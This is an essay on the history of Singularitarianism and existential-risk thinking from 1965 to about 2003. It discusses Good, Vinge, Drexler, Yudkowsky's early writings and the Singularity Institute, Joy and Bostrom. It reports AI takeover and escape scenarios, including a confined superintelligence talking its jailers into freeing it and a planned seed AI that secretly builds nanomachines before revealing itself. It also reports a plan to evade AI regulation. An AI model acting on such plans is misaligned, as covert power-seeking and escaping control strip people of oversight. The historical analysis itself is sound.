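# Singularitarianism and Existential Risk: The Movement and Its Arguments around 2007

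## Where the ideas came from, 1965 to 1999

Singularitarians were a small group of programmers, philosophers and writers who believed that technology would soon create minds smarter than human ones. They called this event the Singularity and thought people should work to bring it about or to make it go well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young American AI theorist, gave the word "Singularitarian" this sense in 2000. The group grew out of transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond human biological limits. Within a few years, many members had come to think that the event they hoped for might kill everyone. Their arguments were about superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human in practically every kind of thinking. These arguments still matter because AI researchers, companies and governments now debate the same prospect, often in terms this group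 chose.

Most of the raw material was older than the group, some of it by decades.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Irving John Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

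The argument's key step is brief. Human engineers build the first ultraintelligent machine, which is by definition a better engineer than they are. It should therefore be able to build a better machine than they did, meaning one better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor. But the definition doesn't specify how large each improvement will be, or whether each will be harder to find than the last. Critics attacked this gap thirty years later.

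B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be a waste of money, but guessed that whoever could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for about twice the price. He also considered the objection that a machine might refuse to design its replacement for fear of losing its job. He replied that it could instead improve itself piece by piece until it was unrecognisable.

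In the paper's best-known sentence, Good calls the machine the last invention that humanity need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The condition is odd because Good expected the machine to supply the method of control, so it would have to cooperate before anyone knew how to make it cooperate. The paper doesn't suggest how to achieve this.

Good had been a little more explicit in an earlier lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good 1959), which already described the explosion and said it could end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters. Good thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Muehlhauser (2012), in a timeline of early worries about AI, lists this lecture as the source of the idea. Good also suspected that no mechanical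 brain would be much use until it was near some critical size, so that the world would pass very quickly from having no good machines to having a great many. He considered work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers valuable partly because it would lengthen that transition and give people time to adapt. Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wanted a single machine under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict, and guessed 1978 as the date.

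Still, Good was mostly an enthusiast. The 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100 billion pounds to the world, and Good valued the machine at a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". Good thought the machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, but it was not.

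### Drexler's self-copying machines

The first extinction scenario to catch on among transhumanists came from the American engineer K. Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, and it did not involve superintelligence. In a later edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler starts from the idea that all technology rests on arranging atoms. Atoms can make soil, air and water or ripe strawberries, depending on how they are arranged. Human methods of arranging them, from chipping flint to machining aluminium, have always been crude.

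Drexler proposed molecular nanotechnology, in which hypothetical machines called assemblers would build things atom by atom. A single assembler would be too small to make much on its own, so a useful factory would need trillions of them, and the obvious way to get trillions is to have assemblers build more assemblers. This copying is also dangerous because the number of assemblers could grow very quickly. If every assembler copies itself in a thousand seconds, one becomes about 69 billion in ten hours, if they don't run out of anything they need.

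The technical survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Drexler's warning that artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones, spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Drexler added that this holds at least if people make no preparation. The scenario, in which self-replicating machines escape and feed on living matter, became known as "gray goo". Like Good's intelligence explosion, it involves runaway growth, but the machines increase only in number, not in intelligence.

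Drexler later regretted how well the image of gray goo had stuck. *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), a press release from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, called the fear of gray goo overactive. It also announced a journal article by Drexler and Chris Phoenix on safe ways to manufacture with nanotechnology. By then, many of Drexler's readers had long seen nanotechnology accidents as a possible cause of human extinction.

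### Vinge's Singularity

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, had been talking about a coming "singularity" since the 1980s. He set the idea out in full at a NASA symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. To avoid the vagueness of forecasts that are always thirty years off, he added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

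Vinge saw four routes to it:

- Engineers build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a single superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

Only the first of these routes comes from Good. Vinge called the computer-assisted routes intelligence amplification and suspected they were easier than building a mind from scratch. He had hoped they would also be safer, but after examining them he was no longer sure, because humans evolved to be competitive over millions of years and a designed mind might be kinder than an amplified person.

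Vinge expected rapid change by analogy with the earlier step from animals to humans. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, which has to try everything out in the world. Humans can run the trial in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at far higher speeds would be as big a break from humans as humans were from animals. Vinge concluded that the event would be "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Good had already claimed that machines would outrun people. Vinge added that people living before the event could not foresee what would follow it. He traced this idea to science-fiction writers, who kept finding that when they extrapolated honestly, they could not see past a certain point in the future.

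Vinge thought Good had avoided the most disturbing implication of his idea, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Drexler had suggested keeping superhuman machines safe by confining them or building rules into them, and Vinge rejected both. He compared a confined machine to a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could do a year of planning in about half a minute of the jailers' time, and would eventually offer them helpful advice that also happened to set him free. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. He thought competition would also defeat a ban, because each advance brings such a large advantage that outlawing it only ensures somebody else gets there first.

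Vinge thought the singularity could turn out "pretty bad". Physical extinction was one possibility, but perhaps not the most frightening, because superhuman minds might keep humanlike ones as components, each bred for a single task. Vinge also allowed that the singularity might never happen. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1993 was up to ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and progress might level off. If the singularity did happen, people could at least influence how it began, and small actions at that stage could have large effects, though Vinge admitted that nobody might know which actions to take.

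### Extropians and the World Transhumanist Association

Transhumanists took these ideas most seriously, and in the early 1990s the liveliest of them were the Extropians. They had gathered since the late 1980s around the philosopher Max More and the Extropy Institute in California, and took their name from "extropy", a word coined to mean the opposite of entropy. Most were libertarians. They trusted markets, technology and individual choice, distrusted governments, and wrote cheerfully about life extension and uploaded minds. Alexander Chislenko, a regular in these discussions, described an ideal future as a free-market society of minds in which nobody used force to coordinate goals.

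In 1998 two philosophers, Nick Bostrom and David Pearce, founded the World Transhumanist Association (later Humanity+). They wanted an organization that was open to transhumanists of any politics and that universities might take seriously. The association's declaration endorsed no party. It said it would be a tragedy to lose the benefits of technology to needless prohibitions, and also a tragedy if intelligent life went extinct through a disaster or war involving advanced technology. The warning about extinction was a change from the Extropians' usual optimism, although many of the same people wrote for both audiences and argued on the Extropians' mailing list.

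### The argument over Vinge in 1998

One of those arguments is unusually well documented. The economist Robin Hanson felt that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much to test it, so he asked 34 people, including Good and Drexler, to comment on Vinge's idea. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) records that thirteen did so, though not Good or Drexler, and that Vinge replied. Anyone could then join an open discussion on the Extropians' list from 6 to 20 September.

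Almost nobody disputed that machines could become as intelligent as people, which surprised Vinge, who was used to hearing that objection first. The most common complaint was about the opaque wall, the idea that nothing can be known about the world after the Singularity. Bostrom pointed out that if this were true, nobody would have grounds for trying to make that world turn out one way rather than another. He thought some things could be known, including that a superintelligence would probably spread into space at a good fraction of the speed of light and that it would keep the values its makers gave it, unless they blundered. Those values could be anything, so a superintelligence built that way might want to turn all matter into park benches. Hanson attacked Vinge's comparison of humans facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing humans. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because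 they cannot think abstractly, whereas humans can, and can have things explained to them. The physicist Michael Nielsen added that physics and the theory of computation set limits on any mind, and that people can work out some of these limits in advance.

In *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Vinge (1998) partly conceded this point and reduced his claim to two statements: that superhuman intelligence looked plausible if progress continued for a few more years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, was by then mostly satisfied and said that the central issue was now timing.

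Robin Hanson saw a gap in Good's argument. An engineer that makes itself one per cent smarter can use the gain to do it again sooner, and so on to infinity, only if each one per cent is as easy as the last. People usually make the easy improvements first. Hanson noted that engineers had been getting better computers for decades, yet chips had improved at a steady rate because the design problems got harder as the engineers got better equipped. Max More doubted that human-level AI would leap ahead at all, since human scientists already had human-level intelligence and had not yet worked out how to build anything smarter. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and firms.

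Vinge still expected a fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which would be much safer. He most feared a sudden takeoff during an arms race between two states, each convinced that the first to build a superhuman mind would win permanently, and each taking bigger risks as the race neared its end. He thought this might cause extinction. Neither Vinge nor Hanson had much evidence. Hanson's examples were of people who had become somewhat better at their work, and Vinge's were of species overtaking one another, but a mind that can redesign itself is not obviously like either.

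The comment that differed most from the others came from Yudkowsky, then a teenager, who wrote that the Singularity was certain and good, and that if it came to a choice between the Singularity and humanity, Yudkowsky's allegiance was to the Singularity. Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence would be better placed than people to discover what is right, that it would have compelling reasons if it exterminated them, and that trying to impose goals on it was a dangerous mistake. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprinted eight of the comments, but not this one. Vinge admitted feeling a strong emotional pull towards Yudkowsky's comment but distrusted the feeling, observing that many of the most successful ideologies present their cause as both good and inevitable, whether or not their claims are true.

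## The first Singularitarians and their case for speed, 1999 to 2001

Mark Plus, an Extropian, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believed in the idea of a Singularity, but he did little with the word. Other Extropians were slow to adopt it. When More (2001) updated their glossary, it still had no entry for "Singularitarian", although More called the term an obvious one to add.

By then Yudkowsky had asked Plus for ownership of the word "Singularitarian", received it, and redefined it to mean an activist. He was nineteen at the start of 1999 and already well known on the Extropians' list. In *Becoming adverbs*, Yudkowsky (1999) mentions having kept a message that contained the phrase "Yudkowskian Singularitarian".

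That April Yudkowsky started a mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) explained that the Extropians' list was full of extremely intelligent people, but that its readers complained of too little practical discussion, too many poor posts, and nobody with the resources to do anything. He vetted every applicant to the new list himself, but expected to relax the standards for any millionaire who thought he might be interested, because the group had more intelligence than money. The rules excluded philosophy, ethics and the question of whether a future is desirable in principle, apart from brief objections to a specific proposal. Members who wanted to argue about these subjects had to do so on the Extropians' list.

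### The nine principles

Yudkowsky published two long documents on 1 January 2000, one about who Singularitarians were and one about how they could succeed. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defined a Singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence through technology is desirable, and who works to that end. Four of its nine principles belong to this definition: Singularity, Activism, Ultratechnology and Globalism.

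Under "Singularity", Yudkowsky allowed members to disagree about what the event would be like. He thought that someone who expected only very fast economic growth and someone who expected every human to become a god should be doing about the same things in the meantime. Under "Activism", he departed from Plus's meaning by saying that believing a Singularity will happen is not enough. He graded effort at 25 per cent for people who help when a chance comes along, 50 for people who look for chances, and 80 for people who plan and create them.

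"Ultratechnology" means that the Singularity is a natural event, not a supernatural one, that people cause with machines. Members could privately think it was also the Christian Armageddon, "as long as you keep quiet about it", but anyone who wanted Armageddon for its own sake should call himself an Armageddonist. Yudkowsky wanted to be strict about this because he expected publicity to attract cranks.

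The principle of "Globalism" excludes people who want a private Singularity. Someone who hopes to be the first to upload her mind into a computer and leave everyone else behind is not a Singularitarian, just as someone who wants liberty only for himself is not a libertarian. The principle doesn't require altruism or belief in a good outcome. A Singularitarian could believe that the Singularity would exterminate humanity, provided she expected it to kill her too.

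The other five principles describe typical Singularitarians without defining them. "Apotheosis" is the hope of endless growth for every human being. "Solidarity" concerns the fate of humanity as a whole and contains most of the argument for haste. "Intelligence" is the principle that members should respect intelligence above any ideology, including Singularitarianism. Under "Nonsuppression", members should not stop others from developing technologies that the members dislike.

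"Independence" means that each member pursues the Singularity as a personal goal and does not have to obey anyone. If all the others died, the last one would carry on. If Alice gives Bob a million dollars for his plan, and Bob hires Carol to write the AI, Alice is not a patron and Carol is not an employee, because each is using the others to reach the same end. Yudkowsky admitted that this principle might reflect his own philosophy more than anyone else's. That September, John Grigg joked on the Extropians' list that believers should be called "Eliezerarians". In *Re: Simplify!*, Yudkowsky (2000) told Grigg to wash out his mouth with soap, insisted "This is not a cult", and referred him to the Principle of Independence. However, Yudkowsky had written the principles himself and chosen who could join the Singularitarian list.

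### The argument for haste

The *Principles* argues, roughly, that somebody will eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence. In its view, the most likely superweapon is military nanotechnology, which could kill everyone, whereas a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. Delay would leave humanity facing the same choice, while about 150,000 people died every day. Bans would drive the research into secret laboratories run by rogue states or terrorists. The *Principles* concludes that humanity's best chance of survival is to create the Singularity as fast as possible.

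Yudkowsky thought that within a thousand years someone would build an AI or start altering human brains, whatever the safeguards. In a million years evolution would produce superintelligence anyway, and in a few hundred billion the universe would become unliveable. Even if he was right, none of this was a reason to hurry in 2000. He also drew on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why there is no sign of other civilisations. He argued that if a species could go on forever with minds like ours, an earlier one would have filled the universe by now, including Earth. But a species that built a superintelligence should be visible too, since Bostrom and others expected such a mind to spread through space. Yudkowsky admitted that he could think of no outcome, from complete success to a complete fizzle, that was consistent with the absence of visible civilisations. If so, their absence is no evidence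 for speed over delay.

The urgency came from nanotechnology. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) estimated when nanotechnology, AI and uploading would each arrive if progress continued at its current rate and neither of the others came first. He gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by 2010, and put AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040. He thought AI was easy enough to invest in that a determined effort could close the gap of about ten years, but that uploading was too far behind to catch up.

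He expected powerful organisations to race for nanotechnological weapons and then use them at once, for blackmail or attack. He thought these weapons lacked the built-in limitations that had made nuclear war unlikely. He thought most people would probably die, and saw a significant chance that nobody would survive. He admitted that this forecast had little basis, because he could not find out what stages the technology would go through or what it could do at each stage, and he found it hard to imagine how governments would react. To estimate when the technology would arrive, he started from Drexler's prediction of 2015, quoted in *Wired* in 1995, and moved it earlier because of reported breakthroughs and investments. Both dates have passed without anyone building an assembler. Nanotechnological war may still be possible, but the deadline that was supposed to justify taking risks with AI was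 wrong.

The deaths are a serious matter if a Singularity would end death. Yudkowsky felt this personally, as all four of his grandparents were alive and he wanted to keep them alive. At 150,000 a day, deaths from all causes come to about 55 million a year. But the world then had six billion people, and a year's delay that cut the chance of killing everyone by one percentage point would save 60 million lives on average. So even if we count only people then alive and assume the Singularity would have saved them all, the deaths favour haste only if a year of extra care would reduce the risk by less than about nine-tenths of a percentage point. Yudkowsky thought delay would increase the risk because of nanotechnology, so his answer depends on the same deadline.

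His main historical example against bans was the atomic bomb. Refusing to develop it during the Second World War could have handed victory to Hitler, or later to Stalin. He favoured stopping dangerous technologies from spreading and opposed only stopping their development, a distinction that is hard to apply to machines that copy themselves. He also argued that for everyone who loved nanotechnology and feared AI, there was probably someone who felt the reverse, and if they sabotaged each other, the field would be left to people with less foresight. Regulating nanotechnology would also lead to regulating AI, he argued, and nobody understood enough to choose which technologies to suppress. He compared the attempt to "trying to steer a car by shooting out the tires".

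These are good reasons for a truce among enthusiasts, but they don't show that a ban shared by the major powers would fail. Later in 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed giving up the most dangerous research altogether, which he called relinquishment. Yudkowsky's own plans do illustrate how a project might escape a national ban. In the *Plan* he wanted Singularitarians to oppose AI regulation and evade any that passed, and he noted that some legislation might force the project to move to Australia or, if necessary, China.

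### Would a superintelligence be good?

Even if we grant the other premises, building a superintelligence first helps only if it turns out better than the superweapon. Yudkowsky wrote that "at least intelligence can have conscience", and that people could rely on it not to be blindly destructive. His meaning in January 2000 is not entirely clear, because the surviving text of the *Principles* is a revision dated 19 April 2001 and was written in at least two stages.

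Some of the *Principles* must have been written before July 2000, because one passage refers to the creation of the Singularity Institute, which existed from that month, as still to come. That autumn, in *Re: v2.5 vs v3.0*, Yudkowsky recommended the *Principles* to another Extropian, looked through them, and noticed that they needed revision. The passages that mention Friendly AI, his term for a superintelligence designed so that its goals are good for humanity, seem to come from the revision that followed. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the first release of his treatise on Friendly AI to 18 April 2001, one day before that revision. The argument for haste doesn't mention Friendly AI, so it probably belongs to the first version.

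In a passage that is almost certainly late, Yudkowsky recalled having been sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical", which he still thought was probably true. He had also believed that such ethics would look like kindness and love, but he now considered that unknown. He added that Friendly AI had made things a bit more complicated.

His earlier writing shows where the confidence came from. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors". He also asked whether an AI that started with no goals could reason its way to some. His one-word answer, preserved in a post on the web forum LessWrong, *Real meaning of life has been found*, was yes. On this view, a superintelligence would discover good values itself, so nobody needed to give it any.

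The *Principles* supports this mainly with an argument from the history of thought. A Neanderthal could not have followed a modern debate about ethics. Almost everyone in the past, including Yudkowsky's younger self, would have reached the wrong answer because nobody had yet thought of the ideas they needed. Presumably people in 2000 were also missing some of these ideas, and a smarter mind would find them.

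That is a fair reason to doubt present moral opinions, but not to think that a smarter mind would act on better ones. People who change their views when they hear a good moral argument already want to do what is right, and an AI might have no such wish. The superintelligence in Bostrom's 1998 example could understand ethics perfectly and still go on making park benches. Yudkowsky later adopted a similar view. He argues on his website that minds able to modify themselves precisely will tend to keep their original goals, and he calls everything he wrote up to 2002 "completely obsolete".

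The assumption matters most in the strangest part of the *Principles*. Yudkowsky imagined that people knew for certain that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, including Singularitarians. He thought all of humanity might still share this "Shiva-Singularity" as a goal, because dying in the creation of something better seemed to him "significantly less pointless than dying of old age or nanowar". He did not want this outcome, and ranked it well below Apotheosis. He also saw some value in facing the possibility openly, because doing so made it somewhat less frightening.

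Still, he was arguing that extinction might not count against the project, much as he had in 1998 when he put the Singularity ahead of humanity. The argument works only if the successor is better than humanity. In another passage he imagined superintelligences breaking people up for spare atoms, and suggested that they might be right, in which case people who understood the issues would agree and commit suicide. If a superintelligence can have any goal, that suggestion is unjustified, because it might want the atoms for something as trivial as park benches.

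### The Plan to Singularity

The *Plan* was about 400 kilobytes long and contained a timetable, a budget and advice on publicity. Its central idea was a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and set off Good's intelligence explosion by redesigning itself. Yudkowsky wanted to finish by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He stressed that these were deadlines for beating nanotechnology, not the most likely dates.

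Yudkowsky thought no single team could afford to write a mind. He therefore planned for volunteers to develop the basic architecture as open-source software, as they had with Linux, and for companies to build an industry on it. The first product would be a tool to help programmers find bugs, since he regarded source code as an AI's natural environment. The best existing model was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had done well at game-playing and chip design. Yudkowsky considered it the only real attempt to build a mind, and found this comforting because it meant there was no long history of failure. He estimated that the project could start with two programmers, including himself, for about $100,000, but would need $300,000 available to be sure of lasting three years.

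An appendix explains how to choose between actions by multiplying the value of each possible future by its probability, adding the results, and taking the action with the highest total. In Yudkowsky's example, one action has a 30 per cent chance of leading to nanowar and a 50 per cent chance of leading to the Singularity. For another action, the chances are 20 and 45 per cent. If *S* is the good of a Singularity, *N* is the harm of a nanowar, and all other futures count as zero, the first action is better when 0.50*S* − 0.30*N* is greater than 0.45*S* − 0.20*N*, which means that *S* must be more than twice *N*. Yudkowsky said he had never used the arithmetic himself, and that the method was wrong for any decision where small changes in the numbers would alter the answer.

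The formula could easily include a Singularity that goes badly, but the example includes only one kind of Singularity, as does Yudkowsky's definition of success. He defined the goal as the existence of at least one transhuman mind powerful enough to prevent catastrophe, and failure as the destruction of all intelligent life in the Solar System. By this definition, a superintelligence that killed everyone would not be a failure, because it would be intelligent life. He added, however, that most Singularitarians wanted to share the Singularity with as many people as possible, and that billions of deaths would probably count as at least a partial failure.

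He proposed fallbacks in case nanotechnology came first. Some people might survive in space stations, which engineers should start designing early. Programmers could prepare an AI that made up for its stupidity by running on enormously fast nanotechnological computers. Failing that, someone might attach tiny devices to a human volunteer's neurons, though he conceded that this could mean skipping some safety precautions.

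If all went well, the new mind would secretly develop assemblers and let them multiply, perhaps for a few hours, until there were enough to disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots. It would reveal itself only then. Grigg, who admired the document, quoted this passage to its author and remarked that it might upset people in power. In *Re: Congratulations Eliezer!*, Yudkowsky (2000) replied, "I know", and said he was working on a section about it.

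Within months he had declared much of this obsolete. He now believed that a small private team could build a seed AI with far fewer resources, without needing an industry, and he no longer planned to publish the code during development. He still aimed to build the AI before nanotechnology arrived.

### The Singularity Institute

The private team needed an employer, so on 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur he had met on the Extropians' list, and Sabine Stoeckel, later Sabine Atkins. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives this date. One scholarly history puts the founding in 2005, but Brian Atkins was signing emails as the Institute's director by early September 2000.

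*Re: Simplify!* (Atkins, 2000) quotes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Natasha Vita-More, a prominent Extropian. She had asked whether the Institute meant to study the coming Singularity and ways of dealing with it, or to "exercise a belief system". "Neither", Yudkowsky answered. "We're here to build the superintelligence." He added that the group had refined its analysis until it knew this was significantly more promising than any other course of action. He was twenty, and the analysis still depended on a date for nanotechnology that he had described as a best guess. The Institute, later renamed MIRI, went on to call for a halt to work of this kind.

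The Institute became a tax-exempt charity in April 2001 and began to accept donations. Yudkowsky's announcement, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, gave its long-term purpose as bringing about the Singularity directly, but also said that it was beginning to "evangelize Friendly AI to other AI projects". In June, Yudkowsky published the treatise *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which treated benevolence as something that depends on how people design a mind. He still wanted speed, but the group now also had to work on making AI benevolent, which the argument for haste had assumed was unnecessary.

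Gordon Worley, another member, tried to combine both ideas in a guide for newcomers, which is undated but already refers to Friendly AI. *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)* explains the Singularity with an AI that designs a processor twice as fast as its own, moves onto it, and designs the next in half the time. If the first step takes a year, the next ones take six months, three months and so on, and the infinite series takes two years in total. This assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of thought, which Hanson had disputed in 1998. It also assumes that a faster designer never has to wait for a factory, though Worley said that nanotechnology would have to help.

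According to Worley, Singularitarians' predicted dates for the Singularity ranged from the time he was writing to about 2030. Most of them thought that if it hadn't happened by then, a disaster had probably prevented it. Worley wrote that an AI built at the time would very likely be stupid, evil or unfriendly, and gave the example of one that is told to love its creator and turns the universe into copies of him. But he thought research would bring the Singularity closer and make it safer at the same time, so he saw no reason to slow down. That would be true if work on making AI powerful also taught people how to make it friendly, but he offered no evidence that it did. He asked readers who were frightened by the Singularity not to block it, and to work on safe versions of AI and nanotechnology instead.

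## Bostrom's definition of existential risk and the dispute over banning technologies, 2000 to 2003

The best-known proposal to give up dangerous technologies came from Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had written much of the Berkeley version of Unix. In the autumn of 1998, the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that people were going to become robots or merge with them. Joy had thought of intelligent robots as science fiction. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, and Joy felt sure after reading it that it understated the dangers. He gave a short talk about them in October 1999, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences later printed as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy, 2000), and published his full argument in *Wired* magazine in April 2000.

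In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) treated genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics as a single problem because each could produce things that copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. In the computer networks Joy had worked on for 25 years, runaway copying at worst disabled a network. In the physical world it could mean an engineered plague or Drexler's gray goo. Robots able to build better robots might outcompete people for energy and space. Joy expected assemblers within about twenty years and computers powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030.

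Joy also worried about who would have these technologies. An atomic bomb requires rare materials and closely guarded information, so for decades only states could build one. The new technologies might require neither. Joy coined the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" for the harm a small group or a single person could then do. Companies were developing these technologies for profit, mostly outside the laboratories where states had kept their weapons research.

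Joy considered two ways to escape the danger and rejected both. Emigrating into space would leave most people behind, and the dangers would probably follow the emigrants. Drexler had proposed a shield of defensive nanomachines that would act as an immune system for the biosphere, but Joy pointed out that immune systems sometimes attack the body they protect. He instead proposed relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

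Joy's precedent was biological weapons. The United States gave them up unilaterally after concluding that they were hard to create but easy for others to copy. An international treaty against them followed in 1972, and one against chemical weapons in 1993. Relinquishment would need inspections like those for biological weapons, but on a far larger scale, covering companies as well as armies and computer networks as well as laboratories. Firms would need new legal protection for the secrets they had to reveal, and everyone would lose some privacy. Scientists would take an oath like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. Joy never listed which research should stop, and he admitted that verification is difficult to the extent that forbidden work looks like permitted work, and that these technologies do not divide neatly into military and commercial uses.

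The precedent is also weaker than he made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years. This doesn't make the treaty worthless, but a ban on self-copying machines might fail after a single violation on that scale.

The Extropians were hostile to Joy's argument. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, published on their website in May 2000, accused Joy of ignoring earlier work on future technologies and called relinquishment unrealistic. Yudkowsky's principle of Nonsuppression had already ruled it out for Singularitarians. Bostrom, who discussed these questions with Joy, took the dangers as seriously as Joy did but proposed a different remedy.

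### A category for the worst disasters

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, began by sorting risks according to how many people they affect and how badly. This gives a grid of six boxes, for which he supplied examples:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

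"Terminal" covers more than death. A life sentence is terminal for a person, and permanent enslavement is terminal for a people, because the victims can never return to the life they wanted. Bostrom used the last box for any risk that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

The word "permanently" excludes disasters from which humanity could eventually recover, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years. Bostrom called the two world wars, the Black Death and AIDS "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", though he granted that they were tragic for the people they struck. Readers have criticized him for the phrase ever since.

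Bostrom's third dimension is probability, by which he meant the best estimate people can make at the time. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. According to Joy, a revised calculation put the chance at three in a million. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but Bostrom still counted the test as the first existential risk people created, because those who carried it out could not be sure.

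Bostrom wanted a separate category for existential risks because the usual ways of handling risk don't work for them. People learned to manage fires, epidemics and car accidents by suffering many of them, but nobody can learn from extinction. Protection against extinction is also a public good that benefits every country and all later generations, so each country has a reason to leave the cost to others.

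### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes, with names partly borrowed from T. S. Eliot. The definitions of three classes refer to posthumans, beings whose capacities far exceed those of any present human.

- **Bangs** are sudden extinctions, accidental or deliberate. A terrorist might release nanomachines that eat the biosphere.
- **Crunches** leave people alive but permanently unable to become posthuman. The survivors of a nuclear war might never rebuild an advanced civilisation, because earlier generations had used up the coal, oil and ores that are easy to reach.
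- **Shrieks** produce posthumans, but only a very narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable. The first person to upload her mind into a computer might improve it again and again until nobody could compete with her, and then stop anyone else from uploading.
- **Whimpers** begin with a flourishing posthuman civilisation that slowly loses what people value.

His main example of a whimper was evolution. Minds that run on computers could copy themselves almost instantly, so natural selection among them would be fast. Those that spent resources on play, art or other "hobbies" would lose ground to those that only worked and multiplied, and the winners might not even be conscious. A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing the others, but societies without such a tax would then outcompete it. Bostrom thought the only way to prevent this might be a "singleton", a single decision-maker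 at the highest level, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought they were to cause extinction, and offered the order as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war and the shutdown of the computer simulation, if humanity is living in one. Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, a genetically engineered disease fifth, and nanotechnology accidents sixth. An asteroid or comet impact was tenth, and runaway global warming was eleventh and last.

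Bostrom put nanotechnology first because he thought a destructive replicator would be much easier to build than a defence against it. A replicator would also need no uranium and no large factory that inspectors could spot. Two states with such weapons might each do best by arming as fast as possible and, in a crisis, by striking first. He thought accidents were easier to prevent, because engineers could make replicators depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, or design them so that almost any copying error would stop them working. These arguments all depend on such replicators being possible to build, and nobody has built one.

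The fourth item has aged better. Bostrom imagined people asking a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It obeyed by turning the solar system into a huge calculator, which killed everyone, including whoever had posed the problem. Its programmers had mistakenly made calculation its highest goal, when it was only supposed to be a means of giving someone an answer. Here Bostrom referred readers to Yudkowsky's treatise on Friendly AI. He thought a war between people and robots of roughly human ability, a common scenario in the media, was extremely unlikely.

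Superintelligence appears again among the shrieks, in scenarios where its makers give it faulty goals or a small group chooses goals that suit only themselves. So its total share of the danger is larger than its fourth place suggests.

The calculator example also shows why the definition needs its second half. The machine comes from Earth and is intelligent, so if it counts as life, Earth-originating intelligent life has survived. Yudkowsky's definition of success two years earlier had the same gap, since it required only that some transhuman mind survive. Bostrom's definition closes the gap by including the loss of potential, since a solar system full of calculators wastes nearly everything the future might have contained. That is a judgement about value, and the definition relies on it even in this example.

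### How likely, and what to do

Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. The figure covers all four classes of existential risk, so it isn't an estimate of the chance of extinction alone. He called it a subjective opinion and didn't give a deadline or a breakdown.

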